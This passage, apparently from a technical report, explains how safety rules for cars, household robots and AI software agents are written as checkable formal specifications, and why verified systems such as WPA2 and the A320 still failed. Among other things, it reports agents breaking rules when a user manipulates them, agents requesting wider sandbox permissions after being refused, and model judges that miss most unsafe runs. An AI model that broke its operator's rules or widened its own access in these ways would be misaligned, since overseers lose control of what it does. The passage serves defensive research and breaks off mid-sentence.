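So nearly two thirds of the vehicles broke at least one rule, although each recording lasted only several seconds. The distance rule wasn't especially strict. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and very hard braking by both cars, which suits an automated car better than a person. For two cars at 28 m/s, these assumptions give a safe gap of about 10 m, compared with 70 m in the RSS example. With a reaction time of one second, the gap would be 30 m. Two formal specifications can therefore require very different safe distances, even though both have proofs.

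The formulas may still be right despite widespread violations, because people do drive too close and too fast. But the violations mean that a formalisation can't be tested simply by checking that ordinary careful behaviour satisfies it. A car that obeys every rule will also drive differently from most of the traffic around it. The Munich group expects automated cars to do this without holding others up, because they react faster than people.

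Turning the law's instruction to stop at a junction into a formal rule also requires numbers. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff require a car at a stop sign to stand still for three seconds with the line less than a metre ahead. About 90 per cent of recorded vehicles satisfied the rule, but most of them did so only because they never passed a stop sign. Compliance must have been lower among drivers who came to one. Some rolled slowly over the line, and others stopped on it or just beyond it.

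### When rules conflict

A driver sometimes has to break one rule to keep another. A specification that requires every rule to hold gives no guidance in such a case, because every available action violates it. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of formalised driving rules, early researchers used deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, to treat laws as duties that a driver may sometimes violate with justification.

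In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy solve this by ranking the rules. A rule is a function that scores each possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of these rules with a priority order, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranking rule less.

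Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 m in front of a car that is travelling at 14 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². The car can't stop in time, but the opposite lane is empty. The rulebook puts hitting a person above crossing a solid line. The figures are invented:

| Manoeuvre | Speed at which the car hits the pedestrian | Time spent across the solid line |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 5.3 m/s | 0 s |
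| Swerve narrowly | 0 m/s | 1 s |
| Swerve widely | 0 m/s | 2 s |

Both swerves are better than braking in lane, because the rule about people comes first. The narrow swerve is better than the wide one, because it breaks the lower-ranked line rule for less time. If the line rule recorded only whether the car crossed, the two swerves would tie. Censi and colleagues therefore advise designers to think about what a car should do once it has to break a rule. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest measuring the energy the car transfers to human bodies.

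A strict ranking can also lead to bad decisions, because even a tiny improvement on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. A car might drive on the wrong side of the road for a minute to gain another centimetre of distance from a parked van. Designers can prevent this by setting a fixed clearance and counting only how far the car falls short of it, so that any extra distance has no value.

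How a rulebook ranks collisions can determine which vehicle a car hits and how hard, and a ranking based on responsibility can lead to the more violent crash. In a simulated experiment, the car's planner suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, with no room to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being at fault. Censi and his co-authors say that this second rulebook captures the idea of RSS.

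They want national or global regulations, not engineers, to set the most important rules and priorities after public debate, and manufacturers to fill in the rest. A theorem in the paper supports this division of labour by showing that adding a lowest-priority rule, or ranking two rules that had no order between them, never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already had. A manufacturer can therefore decide whether its cars should cross a lane marking to give a parked van more room, without affecting the rules about people.

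nuTonomy used about 15 rules for the cars it ran in a limited area. Censi and his co-authors estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including a rule against scaring farm animals.

### Why roads were easier than homes

Driving is easier to specify formally than most open-ended tasks. Its central rules concern distance, speed and acceleration, which instruments can measure, and simple physics relates these quantities to whether two cars collide. Legislators and courts have spent decades deciding who must give way. Collisions cause most of the harm, so a specification can do much good without defining harm in general.

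The formulas still leave out a good deal. The rules for junctions omit pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and they assume that nothing blocks the car's view. RSS does cover pedestrians and poor visibility, but it leaves regulators to decide what values count as "reasonable". Its proof about planning assumes that perception is correct, and Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors handle sensing errors in a separate statistical argument.

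The tea robot has fewer of these advantages. A home has no highway code, and touching people is sometimes part of the job. The resident can also be harmed without a collision, for example if the robot leaves the stove on.

### Household robots

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, nevertheless wrote temporal rules for simulated homes. Some of the rules forbid a dangerous state, such as a liquid close to electronics. Others put events in order:

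G (stove_on → F stove_off)

Their framework tests robots controlled by large AI models at three levels, so that a failure can be traced to its source:

- *Interpretation.* The model translates a safety requirement from English into temporal logic, and a program checks whether the result is logically equivalent to a reference formula.
- *Plan.* The model lists the main steps of a task, and a program checks the list against the rules.
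- *Execution.* The robot carries out the task several times in a simulator. A program merges the runs into a tree of possible futures and looks for a violation on any branch.

The tests of interpretation and planning used 91 long household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome. The tests of execution used 120 short and 91 long tasks in AI2-THOR, which simulates physical interactions in more detail, with five attempts at each task. An updated version of the paper includes models from 2026:

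| Model | Correct formulas | Safe plans | Safe runs | Runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |

At most 14 per cent of these models' plans broke a rule, but between 33 and 73 per cent of their runs did. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the last stage of control. For example, a robot given a sensible plan to put a phone on the counter may put it down beside the sink. Part of the difference may instead come from the change of simulator and tasks. Even so, a model that can state a rule correctly may fail to follow it. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best formulas and the safest plans, yet broke a rule in about 65 per cent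 of its runs.

A robot can also score high on safety because it gets little done. Gemma 3, a model that also receives images, had the highest share of safe runs (77.3 per cent), but only 15.6 per cent of its runs were both safe and successful.

The formulas helped correct behaviour as well as measure it. In one experiment, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 could revise its actions up to three times. Feedback from the formal checker on where the agent had broken a rule raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, while feedback from another copy of the model acting as judge raised it by 5.2 points. The judge labelled 95 per cent of the safe runs correctly but missed the danger in nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe ones. The comparison somewhat favours the formal checker, because the final score depended on the same rules as its feedback, but the judge's high miss rate still makes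 it a poor substitute for a formal rule where one exists.

One test also used a real robot arm, which had to heat vegetables in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can. The rule was that the microwave must never be on with metal inside. The plan that broke this rule in the simulator also broke it on the real arm, while the revised plan removed the can first. Zhan and his co-authors do not count this as evidence that simulation results generally carry over to reality, because they checked the same list of steps in both settings.

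SENTINEL checks only the runs it has sampled, so it can miss violations. Its simulators also do not keep accurate time or model details such as heat exposure, so the stove rule uses "eventually" where a fire officer would want a limit in minutes. The researchers wrote the rules for the objects in each scene, so a run can count as safe even if it causes a harm that no rule covers.

NVIDIA's OpenShell Research also published a note on the subject in August 2026, *Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?* A month later, *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026), from the same series, described how to reason formally about changes to a software agent's permissions.

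*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* ranks robots from 0, for direct remote control, to 5, for full autonomy anywhere. At level 4, a robot completes long missions with nobody on site to help. The survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended level-4 work across a broad and validated range of conditions. The Munich group could test its motorway rules using recordings of thousands of vehicles over seconds of ordinary driving. There is no comparable record of robots working alone in ordinary homes for testing household rules.

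## How much of a software agent's safety can be written as checkable rules?

A software agent is easier to observe than a household robot. It is a language model that acts through *tools*, which are programs for jobs such as looking up a booking, sending an email or paying a refund. Each tool call has a name and arguments, so ordinary software can record it and can block it before it runs. The agent's trace is a list of messages and tool calls, so software can check whether the agent called the refund tool without having to interpret a camera image.

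Many developers nevertheless leave safety to the model's judgement. They put the rules in its *prompt* (the instructions it receives), train it to behave well, or have a second model review what it does. These methods make bad actions less likely but cannot rule them out. A *symbolic guardrail*, by contrast, is program code that blocks any call that would break a written rule, without relying on a language model's judgement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) investigated how many of an agent's rules such code could enforce.

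### Tests without written rules

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University first collected 80 benchmarks of agent safety or security from papers dated January 2022 to March 2026. A benchmark is a set of test tasks used to compare agents. They then classified the rules that each benchmark gives the agent. General-purpose agents can take on almost any computer task, often with a command line and internet access. Domain-specific agents do one job, such as customer service for an airline, with a few tools.

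| Rules given to the agent | General-purpose | Domain-specific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 11 | 49 (61%) |
| Vague goals only | 14 | 5 | 19 (24%) |
| Verifiable rules for every task | 0 | 5 | 5 (6%) |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 (6%) |
| Total | 55 | 25 | 80 |

A typical vague goal is to refuse anything "unsafe", with no definition of the word. If a benchmark has no rules, "safe" means whatever the scoring rewards. For example, AgentHarm rewards agents for refusing to help forge a passport, but does not instruct them to put safety before obedience.

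Benchmark designers also differ on what counts as common sense. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent to ask the user before sharing private information, while MPCI requires it to judge for itself whether the social setting is suitable. Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct rules from the expected answers in existing benchmarks, but gave up because the answers conflicted. In CRMArenaPro, two tasks contain nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead is qualified, but one treats the question as a breach of privacy and the other requires the agent to answer it.

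The rules companies write for the agents they deploy may differ from the ones researchers test in benchmarks. An airline's rules, for example, could be much more exact than those in any of these benchmarks. But the zero for general-purpose agents is unsurprising, because their tasks are open-ended. The designers of an airline agent can go through its tools one by one and consider how each could go wrong, whereas an agent with a command line can do too many things to list this way.

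### From a sentence to a check

τ²-Bench, a benchmark with verifiable rules, includes a simulated airline. Under one rule, the agent must not help a customer who has already flown part of the trip. The rule was in the prompt, but the cancellation tool did not enforce it, so an agent could cancel a flight that had already taken place.

Turning the sentence into a guardrail takes four steps:

1. *Choose the action.* "Help" is too broad, since it could include answering a question. The costly action is the call cancel(r), where r is a reservation.
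2. *Define the predicate.* A reservation may contain several flights, such as an outbound and a return. Let partly_flown(r) be true if at least one of them has departed.
3. *Write the rule.* G (cancel(r) → ¬partly_flown(r)), where ¬ means "not".
4. *Place the check.* The cancellation tool evaluates partly_flown(r) before it changes the database. If the result is true, the tool refuses and returns an error message that gives the reason.

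This is a safety property of the kind a monitor can enforce, because refusing the call prevents the violation.

The rule needs a careful definition of "departed". Suppose a flight due to leave at 14:00 is still at the gate at 14:30. A check against the timetable treats it as departed and blocks a cancellation that the policy permits. A check against the airline's status records gives the right answer if staff keep the records up to date, which is an environment assumption. The rule also covers only cancellation, but "cannot help" presumably rules out refunds and date changes too, so the tools for those need the same check.

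Another equally simple rule is that a ticket must belong to the customer who asks to cancel it. So that the code could check this before cancelling, Hong and colleagues added the customer's ID to the tool's arguments in their own version. The check is only as reliable as the ID, so a company would do better to take the ID from the customer's login than from the model.

### What code could enforce

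In their second study, Hong and colleagues examined the rules for three domain-specific agents: the airline agent, an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) and an assistant for electronic medical records (MedAgentBench). They left out sentences that only gave information, and rules that no action of the agent could satisfy. They then judged whether code could enforce each remaining rule.

| Agent | Rules in scope | Enforceable by code | Share |
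|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 (95 per cent) needed only simple methods. In most cases the code had to check a call's arguments against a database, as with the flown flight. In others it had to reject badly formed calls, show the user a fixed confirmation question, or send a fixed message instead of one the model wrote. The other five rules, all for medical records, needed temporal logic or *information-flow control*, which tracks where data came from and where it may go.

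Hong and colleagues sorted the rules that code could not enforce into four kinds:

- *Persona and style.* A medical assistant must stay neutral and offer no medical judgement.
- *No invented information.* The airline agent may pass on only what the user or its tools have supplied.
- *Procedure.* The agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- *Common sense.* The agent may offer compensation only if the customer "explicitly asks", and somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

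Rules of all four kinds depend at least partly on conversation. A guardrail can block a refund because a refund needs a tool call with definite arguments, but an agent can state a made-up baggage allowance without calling a tool. For rules like these, Hong and colleagues recommend using a second language model as a judge, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Developers can sometimes make procedures enforceable by redesigning the agent. For example, one sub-agent could collect the customer's details, and the next could start only when the first had finished.

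The overall figure of 74 per cent combines different results for rules written by people and rules written by language models. People wrote the 69 rules for the airline and the car, and code could enforce 59 of them, or 86 per cent. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules, and an automated hazard analysis suggested 5,138 more, a small sample of which became 38 rules. No medical expert checked the resulting policy, and Hong and colleagues warn that it may not match what a hospital would require.

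They also call their figure a conservative lower bound, since someone may find a way to enforce more of the rules. But the figure gives every rule equal weight, so a rule about tone counts as much as a rule about doses. Code that enforces three quarters of a policy's rules may therefore prevent much more or much less than three quarters of the harm.

### What a more exact wording loses

Developers can often make a rule enforceable by changing what it requires. The airline's policy is not to offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a substitute that code can check: block the compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word "compensation". A looser version would unblock the tools as soon as a message contains the word. Some invented messages show the effect of each:

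| Customer's message | Has she asked? | Exact match | Contains the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compensation" | Yes | Allows payment | Allows payment |
| "I'd like compensation, please." | Yes | Blocks payment | Allows payment |
| "What will you pay me for this delay?" | Yes | Blocks payment | Blocks payment |
| "I don't want compensation, just a seat tonight." | No | Blocks payment | Allows payment |

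The exact match protects the airline's money, but it turns away most customers who have asked. The looser check wrongly accepts some requests and wrongly rejects others. Either way, people who don't know the right word lose out, including many writing in a foreign language.

Both versions also omit part of the original rule. The policy forbids the agent to *offer* compensation in conversation, but the guardrail controls only the payment tool. An agent that brings up compensation unprompted therefore breaks the policy without triggering the guardrail.

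Jackson's idea of changing the environment instead of the software may work better here. The airline could put a "Request compensation" button next to the chat, and the code could then check whether the customer pressed it, which requires no interpretation. But showing the button to every customer is close to offering everyone compensation, which the airline wanted to avoid. Hong and colleagues treat such rewordings as engineering decisions, in which a company weighs the cost of implementing a rule against the remaining risk.

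### Violations and finished tasks

Developers often worry that guardrails will stop agents from getting their work done. In a third study, Hong and colleagues tested this by running the agents with and without guardrails. The prompt contained the whole policy in both conditions. In the runs without guardrails, the same checks ran silently and only recorded violations.

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, prompt only | Success, prompt only | Success, with guardrails |
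|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| 50 airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| 100 in-car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| 300 medical | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| 50 medical, with a manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

There were no violations with guardrails, which the design guarantees because the code refuses every call that would count as one. It is more informative that task success did not fall. When a guardrail blocks a call, the model receives an error message identifying the rule the call would have broken, and Hong and colleagues saw in the traces that the model often then finished the task in a permitted way.

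The evidence that guardrails *improve* success is mixed. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car assistant and for the medical tasks in the table. The airline gains could easily be due to chance, since GPT-5 went from 34 successes in 50 to 35.

Giving the agent narrower tools reduced violations even without guardrails. In the original medical benchmark, the agent had two generic tools for reading and writing records, and 39 per cent of its runs contained a violation. With eight narrower tools, 23 per cent did.

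The study has several other limits. It counts only violations of rules that code can enforce, so an agent with no recorded violations may still invent facts. Some runs count as violations because the agent could not supply information that a check needed. For the medical agent, Hong and colleagues built guardrails for 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. Most of the others needed expert knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A language model played the users. Because each benchmark run cost about $80, the team tested only two models, and newer ones have since overtaken both. Newer models may well break fewer rules, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o, but a company that cannot accept even one wrong prescription would still want the rules checked.

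### Languages for agent rules

Hand-written checks inside each tool become hard to manage as the number of rules grows, so researchers have designed small languages for writing an agent's rules in one place, separately from the agent.

AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, builds a rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for a shop's agent might have these parts:

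- *Trigger:* the agent is about to pay a refund.
- *Condition:* the warehouse has no record of the returned item.
- *Response:* stop the payment and ask a member of staff.

Progent, another language from 2025, is closer to a list of privileges. Its policies specify which tools an agent may use and with which arguments. A policy could let the agent send money only to three named suppliers, and never more than £50 at a time. Hong and colleagues cite AgentSpec as an example of temporal rules about the order of tool calls, such as blocking every other tool until the user has logged in. A plain list of privileges can't express that rule, because whether a call is allowed depends on what happened earlier in the run.

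Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, survey the kinds of rule that people may want and match them with logics. The list ranges well beyond permissions:

| Rule | Suitable logic |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes a resource only if it owns it. | LTL |
| A sub-agent starts with no permission that its parent lacks. | Permission logic |
| Tool calls stay within the remaining budget. | Trace logic with arithmetic |
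| The chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most ε. | PCTL |
| Content from an unreliable source does not affect the output. | HyperLTL |
| The agent gives up a belief once it has seen evidence against it. | Dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how knowledge and belief change |

They found rules like the first four in existing work on agents. The rule about unreliable sources extends that work, and the rule about beliefs is their own speculation.

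Their main example shows how a monitor applies rules that depend on earlier events. A customer wants a refund on order 4821. The agent retrieves the order, and the monitor records that the order exists and that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. The agent then checks the returns policy and tries to pay the refund. The call is well formed and the order is real, but the monitor blocks the call because a refund requires proof that the item has arrived. The agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

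Facts in the monitor's record can also go out of date. If a calendar agent checks that someone is free but waits a long time to book the meeting, the monitor should require it to check again first. Designers therefore have to decide how long each fact stays valid.

Barke and Murali also point out that a trace is itself the product of a design choice. Suppose the rule is that nobody may acquire a file twice without a release in between. An agent acquires the file, then hands the job to a sub-agent. There are two reasonable ways to record this:

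| Log A | Log B |
|---|---|
| Parent acquires the file. | Parent acquires the file. |
| Parent releases it. | Sub-agent acquires it. |
| Sub-agent acquires it. | Sub-agent releases it. |
| Sub-agent releases it. | Parent releases it. |

Log A and Log B describe the same run, but only Log A satisfies the rule. A specification for agents therefore has to define how real events become entries in the log, as well as which logs are acceptable.

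### Comparing two permission policies

An agent with a command line can do many things through that one tool, so checks on named tools don't restrict it much. NVIDIA's OpenShell system controls such agents from outside. It runs each agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, where a supervisor program checks every outgoing network request against a policy. According to NVIDIA, the policy can let an agent read data from a service but not change anything there. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords outside the sandbox.

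During a long task, an agent may run into a refusal and propose a change to its own policy. A person who reviews many of these proposals will sooner or later miss something. Watson explained in September 2026 how a logic solver can help. A solver is a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. OpenShell's developers use one called Z3. A design note, *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, uses it to compare a proposed policy with the most permissive one that the security staff have approved. With the old policy in that role, the condition is:

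there is a request x such that new_allows(x) and not old_allows(x)

A solver can check whether a policy change adds permissions by searching for a request that the new policy allows and the old one did not. A request consists of the program that makes it, the host and port it goes to, the network layer, the method (such as reading or writing) and the path of the data. If the solver finds such a request, it can be shown to the reviewer as an example. If the solver proves that none exists, the change adds no permissions.

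Suppose the old policy lets an agent read the path /orders/\* and the proposal changes this to /orders/\*\*. One asterisk matches a single part of a path, and two match any number of parts. A reviewer could easily overlook the extra character. The solver might return a request to read /orders/4821/payment, which shows that the agent would gain access to payment details.

Such comparisons work only if the policy language is limited enough. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (November 2026), Raman announced that OpenShell was adopting Cedar, an open language that originated at Amazon, partly because comparing two Cedar policies is *decidable*, meaning that a program can always reach a correct yes or no. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provides a tool that reports, for example, whether a new set of policies is equivalent to the old one or more permissive. Google's *Securing the agentic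 era* (2026) introduced similar proofs for another policy language, partly because AI agents now write policies.

Comparing a new policy with the old one shows whether the new one allows more requests, but not whether the additional requests matter. One additional request could give access to a weather forecast or to the payroll. The comparison also doesn't show whether the old policy was good. If the old policy already exposed the payroll, the solver won't flag a new policy that does the same.

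Comparing single requests also leaves out their order. An agent may have good reasons to read a customer file and to write to a public website, but writing to the website after reading the file could publish its contents. Raman describes temporal policies as a future step for OpenShell. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy language in which each action can change a stored security state that affects later decisions. It also tracks files and processes inside the sandbox, and includes a machine-checked verification of the language.

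### Permitted actions and harmless results

A rule about actions protects people only if the actions it permits have acceptable results. Barke and Murali give the example of an email agent that must reply to each message from a certain sender, unless the sender's address doesn't accept replies. An agent that reads a message, discloses a password and then replies satisfies this rule. The log records only emails read and sent, so the disclosure doesn't appear in it.

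One remedy is to forbid everything that the designers have not expressly allowed. If the agent may only read emails and reply to them, disclosing a password through any other action is a violation, even if the designers never thought of passwords. This works where the request limits what the agent needs to do, as with the list of authorised changes in the office benchmark. It doesn't cover the content of a permitted reply, so the agent could still give a customer the wrong medical dose.

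Barke and Murali doubt that every harm can be formally specified. They accept that privacy and fairness sometimes can be, but give a ban on graphic images as a counterexample, since what counts as graphic depends on the culture. The rule G ¬shows_graphic_image is easy to write, but its predicate is hard to define. A language model could evaluate the predicate, and Barke and Murali see promise in combining formal rules with language models in this way, but they add that such predicates are now "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". A proof about the formula would then depend on the model's error rate, as with the robot's person detector.

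Sometimes the harm depends on who owns the agent. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) defines harm to an owner as a fall in the owner's utility that the agent's action helped to cause. Forwarding a contract to an outside address may be routine for a firm whose lawyer uses that address, but a serious leak for another firm. The tool call is identical, so no rule based only on the call can be right for both firms. The rule also needs to include what each owner possesses, whom they trust and what they have authorised.

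Zhang and Jiang tested a safety system whose lowest layer was 46 fixed rules. The complete system blocked all 176 harmful requests in AgentHarm, which are mostly about crimes against third parties. They also tested it on 27 tasks from AgentDojo, another benchmark, in which an outsider tries to turn the agent against its owner. The fixed rules alone stopped one of the 27, and the complete system, which includes a language model as judge, stopped four. A general-purpose language model with no special rules recognised about 59 per cent of the 27.

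These results look very different from those of Hong and colleagues, who prevented every violation they had defined. But Hong and colleagues wrote their guardrails for one agent's tools and measured them against the same rules. Zhang and Jiang's fixed rules mostly described suspicious commands and file contents, whereas the AgentDojo tasks used ordinary payment and email tools with plausible arguments. To catch an unwanted payment, a rule would have to compare the payee with the owner's request, which the system didn't have. Fixed rules can therefore give a guarantee for the tools and conditions they cover, but may be nearly useless when developers move them to a different set of tools.

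Even a well-fitted rule permits some harm. Suppose a customer has two bookings to Oslo and asks the airline's agent to cancel "the Oslo trip". She has logged in, the agent picks a ticket that belongs to her, she hasn't flown any part of it, and she clicks "yes" on the fixed confirmation question without reading the date. Every check passes, and she loses her seat on the flight to her sister's wedding. Showing the date in larger type or allowing a day to undo a cancellation would help. But to forbid the outcome itself, the specification would need to include which trip she meant and how much she would mind losing the other one, and neither is in the airline's database.

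## How have specifications failed in verified systems?

The airline's agent cancelled the wrong trip without breaking any rule. Verified systems, which have much stronger guarantees, have failed in a similar way when a sound proof was about the wrong thing. The known cases fall into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Invented example for the tea robot |
|---|---|
| Missing property | The designers prove that the robot keeps the door code secret, but no rule forbids it to leave the door open. |
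| False environment assumption | The proof relies on an accurate tilt sensor, and the sensor has come loose. |
| Wrong condition for the real goal | The gripper opens only when two sensors both register the table, and the table is uneven. |
| Vacuous specification | The robot must call for help whenever its fall detector gives a signal, but nobody has connected the detector. |
| Misunderstood requirement | The kettle reports degrees Fahrenheit, and the programmers of the arm take them for Celsius. |

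A false assumption about the environment undermines the premise that the model covers reality. The other kinds of specification failure mostly undermine the premise that a system meeting its specification is acceptably safe. Two of the cases below, an airliner's braking logic and the software of NASA spacecraft, did not involve machine-checked proofs. They belong here because a proof against the same specification would not have prevented the failure.

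### A missing property in Wi-Fi

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point. Both sides already share a secret, usually derived from the password. Each contributes a random number, and both compute the same fresh key from the secret and the two numbers. After the third message, the laptop *installs* the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it, and the fourth message confirms this.

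According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), people trusted this arrangement because researchers had proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the negotiated key secret, and others had proved the encryption protocol secure. For more than a decade, nobody found an attack except guessing the password. Then Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read encrypted traffic without learning the key.

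Their attack resets a counter called a *nonce*, which goes up by one with each packet. The encryption combines the nonce with the key and uses the result to disguise the packet's contents, which is secure only if the same nonce never occurs twice with the same key. An attacker positioned between the two devices can block the fourth message. The access point then resends the third message, as it would if that message had been lost. When the laptop receives it again, it reinstalls the same key and resets the counter, so its next packets repeat old nonces.

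A simplified example with decimal digits shows why repeating a nonce breaks the encryption. Suppose the key and nonce together produce the digits 7 3 9, and the laptop encrypts by adding each one to the matching digit of the message and keeping only the last digit of the sum.

| | Message | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reset | 4 1 2 | 1 4 1 |
| After the reset | 5 5 5 | 2 8 4 |

An attacker might guess the earlier message, perhaps because every visit to a certain website starts with the same text. The attacker subtracts that message from its encrypted version to get 7 3 9, then subtracts those digits from the later packet to get 5 5 5, still without knowing the key.

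Both proofs therefore remained correct. The key was secret throughout, as the handshake proof had established. The encryption proof took it for granted that nonces never repeat, and the handshake proof did not cover when a device installs its key. The missing rule is short:

G (install(k) → X G ¬install(k))

The Wi-Fi standard itself was at fault because it did not prevent a device from installing the same key twice. This failure can be described either as a property missing from the handshake's specification or as a false assumption in the encryption protocol's specification about its environment, which includes the handshake. Windows and Apple's iOS escaped the main attack because, contrary to the standard, they ignored a repeated third message in the handshake.

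The property was easy to write once somebody knew about it, but repairing the flaw was not easy. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found variants of the attack that bypassed their own countermeasures. Researchers later built a formal model in which the attacker can exploit repeated nonces. The model reproduces the attacks when it omits the countermeasures, and the researchers proved that certain countermeasures are enough to keep the keys secret.

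Newer proofs cover more of the steps between a protocol on paper and the software people run. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code, so a programming error that broke one of these properties would have blocked the proof. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, all of which a small program can check. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a description of the processor. If the specification lacks a property, as in the Wi-Fi proofs, a reader has to notice the omission.

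### False assumptions about the surroundings

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three systems that keep a shared record consistent across several computers. All three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, had machine-checked proofs, but the team found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug lay | Number |
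|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The tools that ran the verification | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers the same packet twice, but its connecting code used UDP, an internet protocol that can deliver duplicates, so a server could apply an old update again. One IronFleet bug let its tools report success after the prover had crashed. The researchers also searched for mistakes in the verified protocols, the hardest part to get right by hand, and found none.

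The same pattern appeared in 2026 in a compression program written in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes *fuzzing* the program, which means running it on huge numbers of strange inputs. The application code showed no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to the passage that jmason.ie quoted in April. The fuzzing did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in the Lean *runtime*, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run.

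Careful teams publish their assumptions in advance. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the C code of the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core, behaves as its specification requires. They stated that they assumed the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware to be correct. A later proof covered the compiled machine code, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct. The remaining assumptions listed by the seL4 team include ones about the code that starts the machine, the behaviour of the hardware, and devices that write directly into memory without going through the processor. The proofs also don't rule out every leak through timing, in which one program infers a secret from how long another takes.

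CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. The guarantee applies only if the C language defines what the source program does, and it doesn't cover the assembler and linker, which turn the assembly code into a file that a computer can run. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared CompCert with ordinary compilers on random programs. After about six years of processor time, the tests found no program that CompCert's development version translated wrongly, while every other compiler tested had such errors.

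CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the numbers that an instruction can contain. As a result, CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, although the instruction has room only for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The proof did not catch the error, but the assembler did, so the compiler never delivered a faulty program.

Engineers sometimes deliberately leave a component out of verification and describe only what it may do. Reid explains in *Limitations of ISA-Formal* that the verification of Arm processors omits the memory system because it is too large for a model checker. The engineers replace it with an interface description that permits every legal behaviour of a real memory system. This over-approximation is safe as long as the real memory stays within the description, which engineers have to establish by other methods.

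A verified system can also depend on assumptions about how its separately proved components connect. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a 2025 announcement about SP1, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. One company was responsible for proving the arithmetic instructions, and another for proving the instructions that handle memory and the order of execution. The announcement's listed assumptions included that the mechanism combining these results works, that memory is consistent, and that certain lookup tables are correct. A customer who is told that a system is verified therefore needs to know which connections between its components the proofs cover.

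### The wrong condition for touchdown

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. An airliner slows down on the runway using ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway), reversers (engine covers that redirect the thrust forwards), and wheel brakes. The spoilers and reversers must stay closed in the air. In 1991 a reverser opened in flight and brought down a Boeing 767, killing all 223 people on board.

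The A320 had no direct way to measure "the aircraft has landed", so its designers used proxies. In simplified form:

- G (spoilers_open → (both legs carry at least 6.3 tonnes) or (the wheels turn faster than 72 knots))
- G (reversers_open → both legs carry at least 6.3 tonnes)

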